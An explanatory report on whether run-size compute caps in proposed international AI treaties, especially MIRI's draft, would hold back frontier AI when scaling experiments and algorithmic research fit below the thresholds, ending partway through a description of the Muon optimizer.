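# Small-scale AI research under a compute cap and its contribution to frontier training

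## What does a run-size limit check, and what does it leave unchecked?

A run-size limit allows or forbids training an AI model based on the total amount of computation the training takes. Several proposed international agreements on AI would use such a limit to stop anyone from training a dangerously capable model while ordinary uses of AI continue. However, much AI research needs only training runs well below the proposed limits. Much of this research improves the methods and data used in the largest runs, so a limit on size alone may hold back frontier AI less than we would expect from the threshold.

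### How to measure a training run

The unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip used as a yardstick in this field, can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training.

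*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. During development, engineers design a neural network and train it. A program passes large amounts of data through the network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training begins with pre-training on a very large dataset and continues with post-training, for example on a narrower set of tasks. Deployment consists of inference, which means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks without changing its parameters.

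A developer trains many models, most of them small and soon discarded, before the final training run, which produces the model it releases. All the computing power ("compute") used to build models, including final runs, is development compute, and the part used to test ideas is experimental compute.

For language models, a rule of thumb gives the size of a run:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, so C is approximately 6ND. A model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ*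 on its AI guidelines describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which by this formula would be about 17 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used.

Training compute, C, doesn't measure how efficiently a developer uses it. Researchers measure improvements in efficiency with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new training method has a gain of 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with that method matches a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain over some older baseline, so in this case it is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run-size limit caps training compute, but effective compute can still rise as methods improve.

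### Why proposals use size as a stand-in for danger

A limit on what a model can do would be more direct than a limit on run size. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence, points out in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when containing it may be impossible. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain, so a government can count them and deny access to them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

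Governments had already set training-compute thresholds, but to trigger duties rather than to prohibit anything. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first such threshold; President Trump later revoked the order. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other obligations.

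Run size is a rough proxy for capability, as MIRI concedes. A smaller run with better data and algorithms can produce the more capable model, and the effects of post-training and inference compute are less well understood than those of pre-training compute. No one knows how many FLOP a dangerous model requires. MIRI calls its ban threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. It expects run size to track capability best where algorithmic progress is also restricted. That condition matters a lot for a rule that permits small-scale research, because such research produces algorithmic progress.

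### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed example of a run-size limit comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the full text of a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. It sorts training runs by size:

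- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code, their data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, and the coalition's technical body can pause it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training, although the technical body may grant exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

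A separate ban covers post-training above 10²³ FLOP, mainly to address models that predate the agreement. Many of these took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and have public parameters, so nobody can recall them, but the coalition could still prevent large modifications to them.

These numbers are low by commercial standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates that a run at the ban threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

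The draft backs up the size limits with a rule on hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be housed in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that someone using 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. The calculation assumes the chips run in a faster 8-bit format at half their peak speed.

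### What a shared facility could do in a year

A shared facility here means a computing centre that several states run jointly to give approved users access to AI chips under a global cap. No such facility or cap exists. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished their agreement in July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that the political will was lacking.

Existing public computing programmes show what demand a shared facility would meet. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists the US National AI Research Resource, the EU's EuroHPC and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure as models for pooling compute, mainly for institutions that cannot afford their own. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that users of the large American and European programmes do not govern them. A jointly run centre would therefore need new institutions as well as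 new machines. One provision in the MIRI draft goes some way towards a shared facility, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely.

Now suppose that a shared facility has a thousand H100s and enforces MIRI's size limits and nothing else. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives:

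1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough for 12 runs at the ban threshold, each taking the whole facility about 29 days, or about 1,250 runs at the monitoring threshold, each taking about seven hours. By the 6ND rule, each of the smaller runs could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. If the users kept every run slightly below 10²² FLOP, none would need approval, yet together the runs would use more compute than the EU's threshold for systemic risk in a single model. With ten thousand chips, the total would be ten times larger and every run would still comply. A per-run limit restricts the largest model anyone trains, but not how much research gets done, which depends on the number of chips and the hours they run.

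The MIRI draft narrows this gap somewhat by including "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" in its definition of a training run. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the network. A team that trained 1,250 variants of one design to find the best settings might have to count them as a single run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the ban's threshold. But the definition has no rule for when separate experiments count as one search. A team that tests a new architecture in March and a new mixture of data in June could reasonably count them as two runs, and fifty unrelated teams would have an even stronger case for counting their experiments separately.

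### Limits on runs, on users and on hardware

Under a per-user quota, the facility would cap the total compute a person or organization uses in a year, whatever the size of the individual runs. A group could get around this quota by registering under several names or sharing results with other groups, so the facility would have to know who works with whom. Hardware limits restrict a cluster's speed, the number of its chips or the connections between them, and apply regardless of who uses the machines.

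*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an international agreement. Four of them specify thresholds: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Limits on hardware |
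|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training 10²³ | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁸ |

None of these thresholds limits a user's total compute across runs. Some of the proposals would also license developers or make compute providers check their customers' identity, measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list separately. Such checks establish who is using compute but don't limit how much they use.

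The compute thresholds in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, so what counts as "small-scale" depends heavily on the proposal. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a licensed developer could train a model using a hundred times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The speed limits delay large training runs. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach their limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, while one at Aguirre's ceiling would need less than four months. Limits on the connections between chips are easier to get around. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large training run into many sub-tasks that each obey the limit and together exceed the threshold. None of these limits is much of an obstacle to small experiments, which each need few chips and need not communicate with one another.

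A run-size limit must also define which operations count towards it. The MIRI draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which excludes using an existing model to write training data, because that is inference. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU does require providers to include the generation of synthetic data in a model's training compute.

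### The work that fits below the limit

Four kinds of work could take place in a facility where only the size of runs is checked. Scaling experiments train a series of small models to predict how a much larger one will perform, which MIRI notes companies already do. Algorithm and architecture research looks for training methods and network designs with a high compute-equivalent gain. Synthetic data generation uses an existing model to write, rewrite or grade the material that later models learn from. Developers of reinforcement-learning environments build sets of tasks, and software that lets a model attempt them and automatically scores the result, so that models can learn by trial and error.

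This work produces forecasts, methods, datasets and software, which, unlike the chips, can leave the facility. A developer could use them in a much larger final training run if states later raised or abandoned the cap, or sooner in a secret data centre or a country that had never joined the agreement. To address this problem, the MIRI draft restricts some kinds of research as well as large runs. A size check alone would not provide this protection.

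Free or cheap computing time subsidizes whoever receives it. It also indirectly subsidizes frontier training if the research it supports makes later large runs cheaper, or the resulting models better, than they would have been without the facility. How often research below the run-size limit does so depends first on how much researchers can learn about a large run from a small experiment.

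## What do small experiments tell developers about large training runs?

AI developers spend most of their development compute on work other than final training runs. That work includes scaling experiments on small models, which could continue under a limit on run size.

### How developers spend their compute

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, spent $216 million and $141 million over roughly a year.

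The Chinese totals come from documents that the companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of figures shown to investors, and had to assume the number of years over which the company spread its research costs. None of the three companies disclosed the cost of its final runs, so for most models Epoch estimated the training FLOP, converted it to chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The error bars are wide, with the estimate for one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranging from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

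These percentages are shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experimental work, either between runs or after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If OpenAI's other development work used its chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP.

The figures also don't show how large each experiment was. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the $109 million that MiniMax spent on everything except final runs could have paid for about a hundred such runs, or ten thousand runs of 10²² FLOP. Some experiments have to be large. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI developed GPT-5 from a smaller model partly because testing new post-training methods on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would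 have taken too much time and experimental compute. The breakdown is also becoming outdated, since OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. We have to look at the experiments themselves to judge how much of this work would fit under a run-size limit.

### How scaling laws work

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss, which measures how poor its predictions are, is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how the loss falls as models, datasets or compute grow. Developers also run scaling experiments for reinforcement learning, but the best-established laws concern pre-training.

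The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who worked at DeepMind. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained to test their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on limited data. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs, the formula becomes:

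L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%. Neither affects the 1.69.

To plan a large run, developers train a ladder of small models and extrapolate:

1. They choose several compute budgets. At each budget they train models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run uses the same FLOP.
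2. For each budget, they plot the final loss against model size. The points form a valley. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a model that is too small can't represent what additional data would teach it, while one that is too large has seen too little data to make good use of its parameters. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget.
3. They fit a power law, N ∝ C^a, through the bottoms of the valleys. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line.
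4. They extend the line to the budget of the large run and read off how many parameters the model should have. The number of tokens follows from C = 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues did this with nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They also fitted the data in two other ways, and the three estimates of the exponent a ranged from 0.46 to 0.50. Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

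DeepMind then tested the forecast at the budget it had earlier spent on Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the fits, a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been a better use of that compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. All nine budgets were below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, and even Chinchilla's was below the threshold for its ban.

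### A ladder that needs no approval

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the training compute is C = 6N × 20N = 120N². Doubling the parameters quadruples the compute. The table below gives a ladder of runs, with the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for each and the time each would take on 16 H100s at 40% of their peak speed.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Time on 16 H100s |
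|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.05 | 20 minutes |
| 500 million | 10 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.79 | 1.3 hours |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 5 hours |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.41 | 21 hours |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.27 | 3.5 days |
| 9 billion | 180 billion | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 18 days |

If the formula still holds for a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the loss would be 1.80.

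Every run in the ladder is below 10²² FLOP, so none needs approval under the MIRI draft. The whole ladder takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 22 days on 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to stay undeclared. A shared facility with a thousand H100s could complete about a thousand such ladders a year. Inspectors might treat the ladder as a single hyperparameter search and require approval for the total, but a team could keep the total below 10²² FLOP by reducing its largest model from 9 billion parameters to 7 billion.

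### Tuning small models and transferring the settings

A real scaling study takes more compute than this ladder because each small model must be trained well. Engineers must choose the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between updates) and other hyperparameters. If they choose badly, the measured loss reflects the poor settings as well as the model's size, and the fitted curve is wrong.

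Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, measured how much tuning small models need to yield reliable scaling laws. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it became accurate. Even 256 runs with 4 million parameters take far less compute than one run with a billion, which takes as much as 65,536 of them because compute grows with the square of model size. Earlier researchers had concluded that models below about 100 million parameters were too small for fitting scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to fit them to insufficient tuning.

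Training 256 versions of a frontier model would cost too much, so developers find good settings on small models and transfer them to large ones. One method rescales each layer's initial parameters and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that the best settings stay the same as the network grows. Another fits a scaling law that predicts the best settings from model size. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) searched for the best learning rate and batch size in models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted a power law to each, and checked the results at 220 million parameters.

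Small errors in transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones may not matter much, because larger models are less sensitive to imperfect settings. When Lourie and colleagues chose hyperparameters at random, 7.9% of the choices came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Assuming that this trend continues up to frontier scale is also an extrapolation.

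### Forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and later models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code shortly after the run began, by fitting a curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. That forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's training compute. If it was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each run used for the loss forecast took at most 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and each run used for the HumanEval forecast took at most 2 × 10²² FLOP.

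*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used small experiments to choose the size of its largest model. Its engineers trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. By extrapolating from the results, they estimated that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times their largest experimental budget, would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model Meta built has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The exact size mattered little, because the experiments showed that performance becomes less sensitive to model size as the budget grows. The largest experimental budget was equal to MIRI's monitoring threshold, while the final run used 38 times the compute at which MIRI's ban would begin.

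Meta also forecast benchmark scores, in two steps. Its engineers first used the small runs to predict the probability the large model would assign to the correct answers. They then converted this probability into a score, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which took nearly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The forecast was only slightly too low on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Companies choose which forecasts to publish, so we can't tell from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 cases how often such predictions fail.

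More recent studies report small prediction errors, mostly over shorter extrapolations. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicts the loss of models trained on different mixtures of high- and low-quality text. For mixtures and model sizes outside the fitted range, up to 7 billion parameters, the average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law for models trained on particle-collision data, using runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and predicted the loss of five larger runs with an average error of 0.26%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted benchmark accuracy directly to compute, using runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its predictions for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by less than 3 percentage points on average.

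A 1% error in the loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. For a model like Chinchilla, lowering the loss by 1% would take more than 1.6 times the compute. The formula gives such a model a loss of 1.94, of which 1.69 is the part that no model can remove, and more training reduces the remaining 0.25 only slowly.

### Why Kaplan's fit was wrong

The best-known failure of small experiments concerns the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Kaplan's team recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Under this rule, model size grows as compute raised to the power a, with a equal to 0.73, compared with about 0.5 in the Chinchilla study. If compute increased 10,000-fold, the model would grow 830-fold instead of 100-fold. Developers followed this advice for about two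 years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian and colleagues tested this by repeating the original study in more than 900 training runs, correcting one thing at a time. Their first reproduction, on a large dataset of web text, gave an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting it to 0.73.

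The largest correction concerned the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for each possible token. Kaplan's team had left this layer out when counting compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the last layer accounts for most of the compute in the smallest ones. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan's team had also used about 1.6 billion tokens of warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, for every model. For the small models, this was longer than the ideal training run. Shortening the warmup for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Porian and colleagues then corrected the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, which lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Finally, the batches were so big that small models received only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size, the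 learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size gave 0.50, in agreement with Chinchilla.

Each of these mistakes harmed the small models most, which tilted the line. Larger experiments would have reduced the problem, but they weren't necessary. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent from measurements at no more than 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the largest budget Hoffmann and colleagues had used for their valleys. Unlike Kaplan's team, though, they knew which answer they were looking for, and the error was hard to see in the small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the two recipes are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan tested and diverge at larger ones, although the difference stays below tenfold for much of the range developers use.

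The Chinchilla line may not be perfectly straight. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted the smallest and largest thirds of their measurements separately, which suggests that the best model for a very large compute budget is smaller than their law predicts.

### Where extrapolation fails

Even a careful fit becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. With the Chinchilla values, the part of the loss above the irreducible loss E falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is compute. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast for this part is wrong by about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and by almost 10% after a 10,000-fold increase.

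E is harder to estimate because the losses of small models are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the measurements but diverged farther out, mostly because their estimates of E differed. They therefore advise against choosing a method by comparing predicted losses far beyond the measured sizes. Comparisons close to those sizes are more trustworthy, but frontier developers care about much larger models.

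Benchmark scores change less predictably with scale than loss does. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that one cause is the format of multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so the score depends on the probabilities of the few wrong options as well as that of the right one.

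Developers who only want to know which of two designs is better often don't need benchmark forecasts. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ, so the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. This comparison fails when the data changes, so small experiments are a safer guide to architecture than to the choice of training data. Meta used small models to choose Llama 3's data mixture, but then trained a larger model on that mixture to check it. Meta also found that adding practice problems at the end of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 24%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

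Some designs also become harder to train as networks get deeper. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, contains normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. The original design placed them after each block, which made training delicate. Moving them before each block helped most in deep models that took a lot of compute to train, and researchers took almost three years to agree that the change was worthwhile. Lourie and colleagues later reached the same conclusion with models of at most 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The original design was harder to tune at every size and became only slightly easier as the models grew, which was a warning sign. But their extrapolation was ambiguous. It predicted that the original design would eventually perform better if each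 design had its own value of E, but would stay behind if both shared the same value.

Other problems come from the size of the cluster and have no small-scale equivalent. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, and faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times. Its engineers also had to fix numerical errors, which they found by comparing different ways of dividing the work among chips. They chose a conventional architecture over a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, because they expected training to be more stable. A team that had only used a capped facility could start a frontier run with a good estimate of the right model size, data and settings, but would still have to learn to keep thousands of chips working together for months.

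## Can better algorithms be found with little compute?

Scaling experiments show how a known training method will behave in a larger run. Someone has to invent the method first, and a limit on run size slows that work only if it requires large runs.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, made the first attempt to measure how much compute it takes to develop better algorithms. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models. Both models were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. The catalogue excludes innovations that neither developer adopted, even widely cited ones.

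For each innovation, Barnett estimated two quantities from the paper that introduced it. The total operations are the FLOP used to train every model in the paper, including experiments that remove one component to see whether it matters. The hardware capacity is the combined speed of the chips the researchers used. The table gives some examples, with capacity expressed as an equivalent number of H100s.

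| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | network architecture | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | spreads training memory across chips | negligible | 51 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | divides a large model among chips | negligible | 485 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | speeds up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
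| FP8-LM | 2023 | trains with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | trains models to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat all the paper's experiments in about 28 hours.

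Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of FLOP. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently. ZeRO, for example, divides the data that training keeps in memory among the chips instead of copying all of it onto each one. The result is mathematically identical, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns. A few training steps on a large cluster are enough to show whether the method saves memory or time. A run-size limit does not restrict this kind of research, and a shared facility would provide its main requirement, many chips for a short time.

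### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model (on the order of 10²¹ FLOP), would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

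The hardware result is the weaker of the two because the catalogue gives a hardware figure for only 23 innovations. Seven innovations took more than 10²³ FLOP, and six of those have no hardware figure. Some of those six may well have needed more than eight H100s.

MIRI's proposed thresholds would have blocked even less. According to Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 innovations each took less than 10²² FLOP in total, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval. All 36 each took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, where its ban begins. The experiments behind all 36 used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP combined, which a shared facility with a thousand H100s could perform in six weeks.

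A run-size limit is also looser than the caps Barnett had in mind, which are per-user quotas on the total FLOP a researcher or company uses over a period, for example 10²¹ FLOP per month. At the same number of FLOP, a run-size limit allows at least as much research. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in total, but the largest budget for any single run was 10²² FLOP. A cap of 10²² FLOP would have allowed the project if it applied to each run, but not if it applied to the total.

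### Why recent innovations took more compute

Among the innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing speed per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP in total and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. Barnett therefore thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

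In the catalogue, only one innovation from before 2022 took more than 10²² FLOP, but seven of the eight from 2024 did.

This doesn't prove that new ideas now require more compute. Researchers with bigger clusters may just run bigger experiments, and Barnett found that total FLOP rose with hardware capacity. Some recent entries are also tests of older ideas. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text, appears once for the 2022 paper that introduced it and again for DeepSeek's 2024 validation, which took more compute. Multi-token prediction also appears twice, because DeepSeek developed its own version. So part of the growth comes from companies checking methods before they commit to them, and a cap could hinder this checking without affecting most invention.

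### How far to trust the count

Barnett describes the study as initial work, and several of its gaps make innovation appear to need less compute than it did. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts, early trials and the earlier research that each innovation built on. If the researchers used nine times as much compute on unpublished work as on the experiments they reported, the total for the catalogue would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 months of work for the thousand-chip facility. That would strain a quota, but a run-size limit wouldn't affect the research unless some of the failed experiments were very large.

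The choice of models may matter more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, and innovations from the companies with the most compute could depend on larger experiments. Barnett also left out post-training. When he wrote, post-training mostly used much less compute than pre-training, so its innovations may have needed less compute to develop. But reinforcement learning has been taking a growing share of compute.

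The compute that researchers in the catalogue used is a poor guide to the minimum they needed, because they had no reason to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small budgets. Lourie and colleagues reached the same conclusion about normalization layers as the rest of the field using models of at most 134 million parameters, which hints at how much smaller experiments could be.

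The catalogue also weights every innovation equally, so the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, counts as much as a minor change to the tokenizer. Half of the innovations could therefore account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Barnett suggests estimating the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation as a next step.

For a facility that might operate for years, Barnett's largest omission is the compute used for validation. After discovery, which covers having the idea and getting the first evidence that it works, an improvement is validated in larger and larger runs until a developer will risk an expensive one on it. Barnett counts 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP for the Chinchilla scaling laws, less than a fifth of what DeepMind then used to check them by training Chinchilla itself. For most innovations, the later tests are scattered across several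 papers or were never published. The Muon optimizer is an exception, with tests documented from a hobbyist contest up to some of the largest open models.

### How Muon works

An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW, the standard choice for large language models, scales the change for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole layer at once, treating its parameters as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. At each step t it does the following:

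1. It takes the gradient G, a matrix showing which small changes to the layer would reduce the loss fastest, and adds it to a running total of earlier gradients: Mₜ = 0.95Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ.
2. Any such matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions of change and Σ gives the strength of each. Muon sets all the strengths to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
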